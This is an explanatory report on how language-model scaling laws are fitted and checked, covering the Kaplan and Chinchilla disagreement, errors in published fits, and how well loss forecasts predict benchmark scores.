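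This makes it possible to rule out many fits at once. In the worked example, all fits with E between 1.9 and 2.0, C between 0.7 and 0.8, and an exponent a between 0.3 and 0.4 predict a loss of at least 2.01 at 10 billion parameters. The prediction is lowest when E and C are smallest and a is largest. The observed loss is 1.85, so all of these fits overestimate it by at least 8 percent.

The search calculates this unavoidable error for each run, converts it to a Huber penalty and averages the penalties. The average is a lower bound on the fitting loss of every fit in the box. If the bound is no lower than the fitting loss of the best fit found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it halves the box along its widest side and calculates a tighter bound for each half. It always works next on the box with the lowest bound, and stops when the fitting loss of the best fit found so far is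 within a chosen tolerance of that bound. No fit in the search range can then be better by more than the tolerance.

A second version of the search considers all fits whose fitting loss is close to the best and finds the highest and lowest losses they predict at a larger scale. Mlodozeniec and Frei prove that both versions always finish and that their bounds are correct, but only for the chosen formula and the chosen limits on its fitted constants. The time needed can also grow exponentially with the number of these constants, so the second version takes under a minute for a formula with three but required too much computation at tight tolerances for the Chinchilla formula, which has five.

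One demonstration uses ten artificial losses spread over training compute from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, with 2 percent random noise. The fitted curve is E + A/C^a, where C is training compute. The fitting losses of two fits differed by less than 0.12 percent, and each was certified to be within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Across all fits within 1 percent of the best, the predicted loss at that scale was between 0.120 and 0.239.

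The curves are so flat at large scale that a twofold range in loss can become a 74.6-fold range in compute. In the worked example, lowering the loss from 1.85 to 1.80, or less than 3 percent, takes about three times as many parameters.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed these data to be ambiguous, so the 74.6 shows what can happen but doesn't estimate what usually happens. The data come from a broken power law with no floor, whose exponent changes from about 0.47 to about 0.33 at 1.7 × 10^18 operations. If that curve continues to 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the fitted range, the loss is about 0.045. This is below the whole certified band, so both fits predict far too high a loss. The fitted formula has a constant exponent, so it can imitate the flattening only by adding a floor that the true curve lacks. The certified band gives the full range of predictions from near-best fits of one formula,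 but the true loss can fall outside it if that formula is wrong.

They also examined four published ladders:

| Ladder | Runs used in the fit | Largest training compute in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3, from Meta | 133 | 10^22 |
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM dataset | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Delphi, from the Marin project | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 |

For each ladder, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, close to the original 4,500. They then searched for other sets of five parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well as the set the procedure returned, and chose the two with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the largest compute. The two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

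The factors of 14 to 146 do not measure ambiguity alone, because the standard procedure had not found the best fit to any of the four ladders. According to the certified search, its fitting loss was between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. A better optimiser might therefore have ruled out some of the alternative fits. On Llama 3, starting from 32 points gave a better fit than starting from 3,125, because the two grids had different points. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found the extreme predictions with an ordinary local search, so the full range among fits of that quality can only be wider. A researcher who used the standard procedure on these ladders could have obtained very different forecasts, but for real data it is still unknown how much of that disagreement would remain after perfect optimisation.

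### How well extrapolation has worked

Many forecasts have been much more accurate than these ranges might suggest. Choshen and colleagues collected the training records of 485 language models from more than 40 families and estimated over 1,000 scaling laws from them. Models in the same family share an architecture and training data. For each family, they set aside the models with the most parameters, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the rest, and compared its predictions with the losses of the models they had set aside. They used squared errors and found the same trends with the Huber loss.

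The best average error that Choshen and colleagues typically obtained when predicting the largest model's loss was about 4 percent. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 percent, so the formula added information. Loss varies by 3.5 percent between seeds, so an error of 4 percent is also close to the limit set by noise. Choshen and colleagues argue that predictions with errors of up to 20 percent can still be useful, because published changes in model design often alter the loss by more than that.

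Accuracy varied widely between model families in one experiment that took A and a from an earlier study and fitted only the remaining numbers. The prediction for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's loss, made from a single 1-billion-parameter model, was within 1 percent. For OPT, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters, the error was 37 percent when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent with 13 billion and 15 percent with 30 billion.

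Choshen and colleagues found that predictions were considerably more accurate when they fitted scaling laws to the losses at checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, as well as to the final losses. The practice is questionable in theory because most training runs gradually reduce the size of parameter adjustments on a schedule planned for the full run, so the loss halfway through is higher than a complete run of half the length would have reached. They call it unprincipled but recommend it because it worked. They also advise leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training, when the loss is erratic. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, this reduced errors from over 15 percent to between 4 and 10 percent.

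"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" describes five models as a safe number for a fit. Adding several small models can be better than adding one larger model, because any single run may be unusual. For example, adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made predictions worse, even though it was closer in size to the target. Researchers could not detect this problem through cross-validation, which leaves out each model in turn and predicts it from the others. A developer with enough money can instead train the target model itself for about 30 percent of its training run and predict the rest.

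The five fitted numbers were also closely related. Across most families, the logarithm of A rose almost linearly with a. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the formula may need fewer adjustable numbers. The same pattern would appear if the runs determined A/N^a at typical model sizes but left the exponent uncertain, since a higher exponent then requires a larger A. This trade-off allows different pairs of A and a to fit the runs almost equally well.

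Putting errors of 4 percent and disagreements of 14-fold or more in the same units makes them easier to reconcile. In the worked example, the loss at 10 billion parameters is 1.85. Losses within 4 percent of that value correspond to models with about 3 billion to 61 billion parameters, because most of the loss is irreducible and only the remainder depends on size. A prediction can therefore be accurate enough to show that a large model will beat its predecessors but of little use for deciding how large it should be. The extrapolation distances also differ. Choshen and colleagues mostly predicted the next model in an existing family, and their example of a long extrapolation was a Pythia model 34 times as large as those in the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei compared predictions at 300 times the compute.

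### What a held-out scale test adds

A held-out scale test fits the curve without one or more larger runs, then compares the curve's predictions with the losses from those runs. In the worked example, no analysis of the three original losses could distinguish the true formula from the exponential, but one run at 10^11 parameters would be enough to distinguish all three curves. At that size, the true formula gives a loss of 1.76, the straight line 1.58 and the exponential 1.85, and these differ by more than the variation between seeds.

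The Marin project ran such a test with Delphi. Before training the largest Delphi model (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens), the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The project's model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that the forecast was accurate to within 0.2 percent and needed only a 300th of the final run's compute. In the worked example, a 0.2 percent error in the loss at 10 billion parameters corresponds to a difference of only about 7 percent in model size.

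Delphi is also one of the four ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found a disagreement of at least 14-fold. That result and the 0.2 percent error can both be right, because the small runs and the standard procedure allowed very different forecasts, and the one the team made was accurate. The Marin team had also settled on a fixed recipe for changing the training settings with scale, which makes a large run less likely to depart from the trend because of bad training.

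Registering the forecast in advance matters more when curves that fit about equally well give different forecasts. A researcher who already knows the large model's loss can try different starting grids, ranges of runs and penalties until one gives the right answer, and each choice will look reasonable. A registered forecast prevents this. It also makes an error informative, although either the formula or the training run could be at fault. Repeating the large run with other seeds helps to show which, and Marin released models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations with more than one seed.

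One successful forecast supports the formula up to the scale of the test, for models trained in the same way on similar data, but it is weaker evidence for larger scales. In the worked example, a test at 10^11 parameters would rule out the straight line and the exponential, but not any broken power law whose next bend lies beyond that point. Each extension to a larger scale needs its own test, which is most informative where the predictions of the remaining fits differ by clearly more than the variation between seeds.

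## Why did two major studies give different scaling laws?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, advised them to increase model size and data about equally. Both groups had fitted power laws to many training runs, and the fits looked good in both studies. Other researchers have since explained most of the disagreement, and they found errors in the Chinchilla study too.

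### What each study advises

Each study gives a compute-optimal rule, which is the combination of model size N and training tokens D that gives the lowest loss for a training compute C. For Kaplan and colleagues, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In the Chinchilla rule, both grow roughly as C^0.5. The two exponents add up to 1 in each case because C is about 6 × N × D. For a 100-fold rise in compute, the advice is:

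| | Kaplan and colleagues | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens per parameter | Falls by a factor of 8 | Unchanged |

After training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, a developer would next train a 29-billion-parameter model on 69 billion tokens under the first rule, or a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens under the second.

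Kaplan and colleagues also say that D should grow as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting when a model trains until its loss has almost stopped falling. This rule is easy to mistake for their advice on compute, but they note that training this way is not usually the most efficient use of compute. For 100 times the compute, it would mean 14 times the parameters and 7 times the tokens. Their compute-optimal rule has data growing much more slowly, at about N^0.37.

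Developers broadly followed the 2020 advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Both were much too large for their compute, according to the Chinchilla rule.

### How the two studies worked

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models, regardless of size, for 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens per model. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warm-up) and then fell gradually to zero. They recorded the loss throughout each run and used these intermediate values, instead of separate shorter runs, to find which model size had the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

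The Chinchilla researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways.

Approach 1 also compares losses along training runs, but it uses four runs for each model size. The learning rate fell over a different number of tokens in each run, and the longest schedule was 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating the sizes of those models to compute, and got an exponent of 0.50.

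Approach 2 uses nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. Within each budget, larger models are trained on fewer tokens. Loss rises when a model is too small to have enough capacity or too large to get enough data, so a graph of loss against the logarithm of model size is U-shaped. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. They then fitted a power law relating best size to compute across the nine budgets, which gave an exponent of 0.49.

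Approach 3 fits the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses and derives the best split from it. If D is replaced by C/(6N), setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5. The researchers fitted values of 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β, which give an exponent of 0.46.

These estimates put the best model size for Gopher's compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. They also trained two models with 10^21 operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the 2020 rule recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

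Both comparisons are good evidence that the 2020 rule made models too large, but comparing two sizes cannot determine an exponent. The Gopher comparison is also confounded, because Chinchilla used a slightly different mixture of data and a newer optimiser, AdamW, which lowered the loss on its own in separate tests.

### Tracing the disagreement

The Chinchilla researchers attributed the difference between the two scaling laws to the learning rate. Losses measured partway through a long run are higher than those of complete shorter runs, which makes short training look worse than it is. This effect is real, but the researchers did not test whether it was large enough to change the exponent.

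Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause, which was that the two studies counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, the numbers in the token vectors, from N and C because models of different depths then fell on a single, cleaner curve.

The omission hardly matters in a large model. Pearce and Song estimate the number of omitted parameters at about 47,500 × N^(1/3), where N is the number counted. That is 4 or 5 percent of the total when N is 1 billion, about half when N is 10 million, and 83 percent when N is 1 million. When N rises tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the model's true size therefore rises only 3.5-fold. If data also grow 3.5-fold, in line with the Chinchilla rule, compute counted in the 2020 way grows 35-fold. The exponent for model size is then log 10/log 35, or 0.65, instead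 of 0.5. The omission also understates the compute used by the smallest models, so they rank best in more of the comparisons at low compute, which makes the trend steeper still.

To measure the whole effect, Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from the Chinchilla formula for models in the 2020 size range and left the embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with constants that other researchers had refitted. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

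Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the causes through experiments at close to the 2020 study's scale. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected its settings one by one. They analyzed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web-text datasets. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size that the fitted power law accounts for.

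| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | R², RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.997 |

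The starting values are above 0.73 because that figure is an adjusted one. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88, then lowered it because they knew their batch size (the number of tokens per step) was inefficient for some runs. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but left the other faults in place, they got 0.717, close to the adjusted figure.

The last layer of the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the table of token vectors. Looking up a vector takes almost no compute, but computing the scores takes a full matrix multiplication. Leaving this layer out understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smaller ones. This is largely the same error that Pearce and Song identified.

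The warm-up in the 2020 study lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best amount of data would have been less than that, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warm-up. This inflated the best number of tokens measured at small budgets and made that number seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

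The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because small models reached their compute limit after only a few hundred steps. For each model size, Porian and colleagues separately chose the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how the AdamW optimiser averages past gradients.

Learning-rate decay, which the Chinchilla study had proposed as the cause of the disagreement, turned out to have little effect on the exponent. Matching the decay to the length of each run changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached about 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay is still worth using, because it lowers the loss and the benefit grows with compute.

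The table doesn't give each cause a fixed share of the gap, because the size of each step may depend on the order of the steps and the range of models. Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommends, which could favour that study's answer. They checked their tuning results and concluded that the effect was probably small. The tuned settings also gave similar exponents on the second dataset, which they had not used for tuning.

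### A published fit that did not match its own data

These corrections support the Chinchilla exponent of about 0.5, but one of the study's three estimates of it, Approach 3, was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat that estimate. They recovered data for 245 runs from a graph in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. The colour scale limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the same formula to the rest.

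| | Published fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α, for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β, for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Tokens per parameter for Chinchilla | About 70 | About 20 |

The printed formula fitted the recovered runs badly, mostly because the paper rounds β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in its source files. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, that rounding raises the data term by 13 percent.

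Even the unrounded values fitted the data significantly worse than the new ones, because the original optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum fitting loss. It was set to stop when further steps barely reduced that loss, but the Chinchilla researchers had averaged the loss over all runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation.

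The same fault affected the reported uncertainty. The paper gives an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, obtained by refitting the formula to random subsets of the runs. Each refit stopped close to its starting point, so they all gave nearly the same exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues ran each refit to completion and got an interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so getting one as narrow as the published interval would take about 2,500 times as many training runs, or 600,000.

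*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later recovered the data again with a different method and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval in another way, by starting every refit from the finished fit.

One warning sign in the original Chinchilla paper was that, for Gopher's compute, Approach 3 recommended a model of 40 billion parameters while Approach 1 recommended 67 billion. The paper attributed the difference to a slight curvature in the data and to the way its penalty discounted the low-compute runs. That was plausible, but the new constants give about 72 billion, so most of the difference came from the optimiser.

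The main recommendation still holds. The corrected exponent agrees with the other two approaches, and so does the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the researchers used for Chinchilla. The ratio is much less certain at larger scales. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with their fit. At 10^26 operations, the best model size could therefore be anywhere from 0.65 trillion to 2 trillion parameters.

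### A bias in the parabolas

Approach 2 avoids the difficult search for five constants, and developers including Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have used it. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can give wrong answers even when the data contain no noise. They calculated losses from a known formula, fitted parabolas to them, and compared the resulting estimates with the true best sizes. They identify three sources of error.

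The most basic problem is that a parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, but the valley in the loss is symmetric only if α and β are equal. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the lowest point of the fitted parabola shifts towards the shallower side.

This shift grows with the range of model sizes, because a parabola approximates the valley well only near the bottom. With the published Chinchilla exponents and sizes from half to twice the best one, the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 operations was 0.3 percent too low. With sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, it was 5.1 percent too low, or 23 percent for a formula with α three times β. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but the recommended sizes are wrong.

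The remaining source of error is poor centring. Researchers do not know the best size in advance, so the sizes they test may lie mostly to one side of it. If they miss by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again correct. If the miss grows with the budget, the exponent is also wrong. Testing a narrow range of sizes makes this error worse, although it reduces the error from asymmetry. In simulations that combined asymmetry with poor centring, the predicted number of tokens was wrong by up to 35 percent.

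To estimate what this might cost, Czech and colleagues recovered data from a graph in Meta's paper on Llama 3, whose largest model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At that scale, fitting parabolas gave about 60 percent more tokens and a correspondingly smaller model than fitting the full formula. According to the full formula, a better split would have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. They estimated the saving at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed.

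This estimate treats one of two fits as the truth, and nobody has trained the alternative model to check it. Asymmetry also explains little of the difference, because Llama 3's two exponents are almost equal, and increasingly poor centring wasted only 0.2 percent of the compute in a simulation with those exponents. When Czech and colleagues removed badly centred runs and budgets where the valley was too flat to locate, the two methods nearly agreed. Flaws in the experiment's design therefore seem to have mattered more than the shape of the formula.

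Czech and colleagues recommend Approach 3 with a more reliable search. For any given α and β, least squares gives the best E, A and B directly, so the program only has to search for α and β. This solves the optimisation problem, but the result still depends on which runs are included. When they fitted only the Chinchilla runs below 10^21 operations, the exponent for model size was 0.56 or 0.57, depending on the method, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 with the larger runs included. The original paper had also noted that its smaller and larger runs gave somewhat different trends.

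### Why good fits hid the errors

The R² values from Porian and colleagues would not have helped anyone choose between the two studies. On RefinedWeb, R² was 0.999 when the exponent was 0.835 and 0.997 when it was 0.497. R² measures how closely the best sizes follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. An overlong warm-up or a missing layer shifts the points by an amount that changes steadily with scale, which tilts the line without scattering the points. A bootstrap interval doesn't reveal this error either, because every resample contains the same shift. R² can also fail to separate competing formulas. In a comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.995 and a rival had 0.998, but the Chinchilla formula's error was three times the rival's when predicting larger models.

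Loss is also a poor guide to the best split, because it changes very little near the best model size. With Gopher's compute, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for a model of 72 billion parameters and 1.993 for one of 280 billion. The difference is 1 percent, about the same as the variation of 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds. But by the same formula, a model of the right size could reach 1.993 with 53 percent of the compute. A scaling law can therefore predict loss to within 1 percent and still lead a developer to waste nearly half of the training compute.

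Both original studies found that loss falls smoothly with scale, and so did Porian and colleagues. The finding survived errors that changed the advice about model size. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the 2020 setup, leaving out the last layer understated compute, while poor training settings made the loss too high. The two errors almost cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute nearly matched the corrected one.

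The rate at which loss falls as compute increases is less certain. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 value, when they included an irreducible loss. Pearce and Song give 0.178 for the Chinchilla study.

Roughly equal growth of model size and data has also held up for language models, but the exact exponent varies. The Chinchilla researchers got 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. On OpenWebText2, DeepSeek reported 0.578, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518 and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. If compute rises 100-fold, the best number of parameters rises 14-fold with DeepSeek's exponent and 11-fold with Porian's. The best number of tokens per parameter is even more sensitive to the setup. On RefinedWeb, it ranged from 8 to 1,536 across compute budgets in the reproduction of the 2020 study, and from 14 to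 16 after all the corrections.

Independent researchers found these problems by changing things that the original studies had held fixed, such as the warm-up, the parameter count and the fitting program. They also worked out how a developer would train a model based on each fit. One fit's exponent of 0.454 seemed close to the other estimates of 0.49 and 0.50, but the fit implied training on 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with the 20 that the study's own model was trained on.

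## Does lower loss predict better task performance?

Developers want to know whether a planned model will answer questions correctly or write working code. To predict this, they need to convert the model's predicted loss into a predicted task score. The predicted scores are fairly accurate for averages over many tasks and much less accurate for single tasks.

### The two-step forecast

Researchers usually predict a planned model's task performance in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict its loss from model size and data, then use a second fitted curve to convert that loss into an error rate. This method assumes that two models with the same loss will make about the same number of mistakes, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that several studies have found this to be roughly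 true, with exceptions.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used this formula for the second step:

error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss on held-out web text, and the error is the fraction of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tasks. The error approaches ε as the loss increases. The constants k and γ set how far the error falls below ε and how sharply it responds to loss. With invented values of ε = 0.85, k = 2.5 and γ = 1, losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 give error rates of 72.6, 64.5 and 51.2 percent. The first 0.5 drop in loss reduces the error rate by about 8 percentage points, and the second reduces it by about 13. Small models have higher loss, so they fall on the flatter part of the curve, where its shape is hard to estimate.

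Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted a loss curve to five models with at most 411 million parameters, which together used roughly 1/300 of the compute of the target runs. The curve predicted the loss of two large runs to within 0.7 percent. Fitting the curve for average task error also required a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute used to about 1/20 of the target's. Without that model, the predicted average task error for the largest RedPajama model was off by 10.64 percent instead of 0.05 percent.

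The table gives the relative prediction errors for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA consist of science questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most likely continuation of a description.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
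| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

A prediction that misses by 80 percent could say a model will get 54 percent of answers wrong when it actually gets 30 percent wrong. The predicted averages are much more accurate, probably because misses in opposite directions cancel. The 0.05 percent miss is smaller than usual for this method, which missed by 2.94 percent on RefinedWeb and by 3.6 percent for a smaller RedPajama model trained on 900 billion tokens.

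The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This is a sensible way to avoid averaging noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate the result. But the filter excludes tasks on which small models show no ability yet, where a forecast would be most useful to anyone worried about sudden jumps.

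### How often single tasks follow the trend

Lourie and colleagues went back to all 46 tasks. They plotted performance against loss for each one and sorted the plots into six patterns:

| Pattern | What happens to performance as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises, with little variation around the trend |
| Noisy | It rises, with a lot of variation around the trend |
| Inverse | It falls |
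| Nonmonotonic | It switches between rising and falling |
| Trendless | It stays flat, or varies too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, rises abruptly and levels off |

Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. The definitions are informal, so the count doesn't depend on one formula, but another researcher might classify borderline cases differently. The models are also small by current standards, and a task that shows no trend up to 6.9 billion parameters may be too hard for models of that size. The 39 percent describes these models and tasks, not the probability that a forecast for a new task will succeed. It does show that failures are common on ordinary benchmarks. Even CommonsenseQA, one of the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues kept, was nonmonotonic.

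The choice of validation data, the held-out text on which researchers measure loss, can also change how models compare at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, while the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. Switching the validation data changed the measured losses but not the models or their task scores. A fitted curve from loss to task error therefore applies to a particular combination of training data, validation data and task.

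To test the effect of the task setup, Lourie and colleagues compared these results with DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. Of the ten tasks the projects shared, three showed different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. Performance on MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

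The projects differed in model architecture, prompts, answer format and number of worked examples, and for CommonsenseQA also in the number of answer choices. Nobody changed these one at a time, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Software errors can also affect results. For the task SIQA, the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their tests had wrong answers marked as correct, and Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

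### What a published success proves

Lourie and colleagues could count the failures because Gadre and colleagues had released results for all 46 tasks. If Gadre and colleagues had published results for only the 18 predictable tasks, readers would have seen no failures.

A published success shows that a forecast worked for one task in one setup. To estimate how often such forecasts work, a reader also needs to know how many the researchers tried. Suppose a method has no real predictive power, but each forecast has a 10 percent chance of being close enough to count as a success. A team that tries 20 tasks has an 88 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.9^20 is 0.88. If the team publishes only its successes, readers can't distinguish its method from one that works. Registering forecasts in advance doesn't solve this unless the team also publishes the ones that failed.

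### Why wrong options matter

Many of these tasks are multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain that accuracy on such tests is hard to forecast partly because it depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In the usual scoring method, a model assigns a probability to each option as a continuation of the question, and the software counts the item as correct if the right option has the highest probability.

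Here is an invented example with four options. The probabilities don't add up to 1 because the model also assigns some probability to other text.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Right option's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 33% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 33% | 0 |
| Another medium model | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 33% | 1 |
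| Large | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 1 |

The first medium model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does, which lowers the loss on that answer from 2.30 to 1.61. Its score is still zero because the most likely wrong answer has also become more probable. The second medium model gives the right answer the same probability as the first but gets the item right, because it spreads the remaining probability more evenly across the wrong answers. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability would not distinguish the two medium models.

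Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute after each step in computing the score. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, about 90 percent of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only 40 percent did after they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the options' probabilities and the ideal of 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, did not bring the correlations back to their level before the division.

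Averaging over many items doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer, so the changes need not cancel out. One possible remedy is to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every item. Right and wrong options tended to become more probable together as compute grew, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough. They measured correlations and didn't try to predict the scores of larger models, so their results explain why forecasts of scores might fail but don't show how large the errors would be.

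### GPT-4's advance predictions

OpenAI made an early and influential forecast of a task score for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. One was for the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from the run. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

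The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group.

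The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which isn't finite when the rate is zero, and very low pass rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. This makes the forecast good evidence that an ability small models already have to some degree can improve predictably, but not that anyone could have predicted when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed. Outsiders can't repeat the fit because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. The report also doesn't list every score that OpenAI tried to predict.

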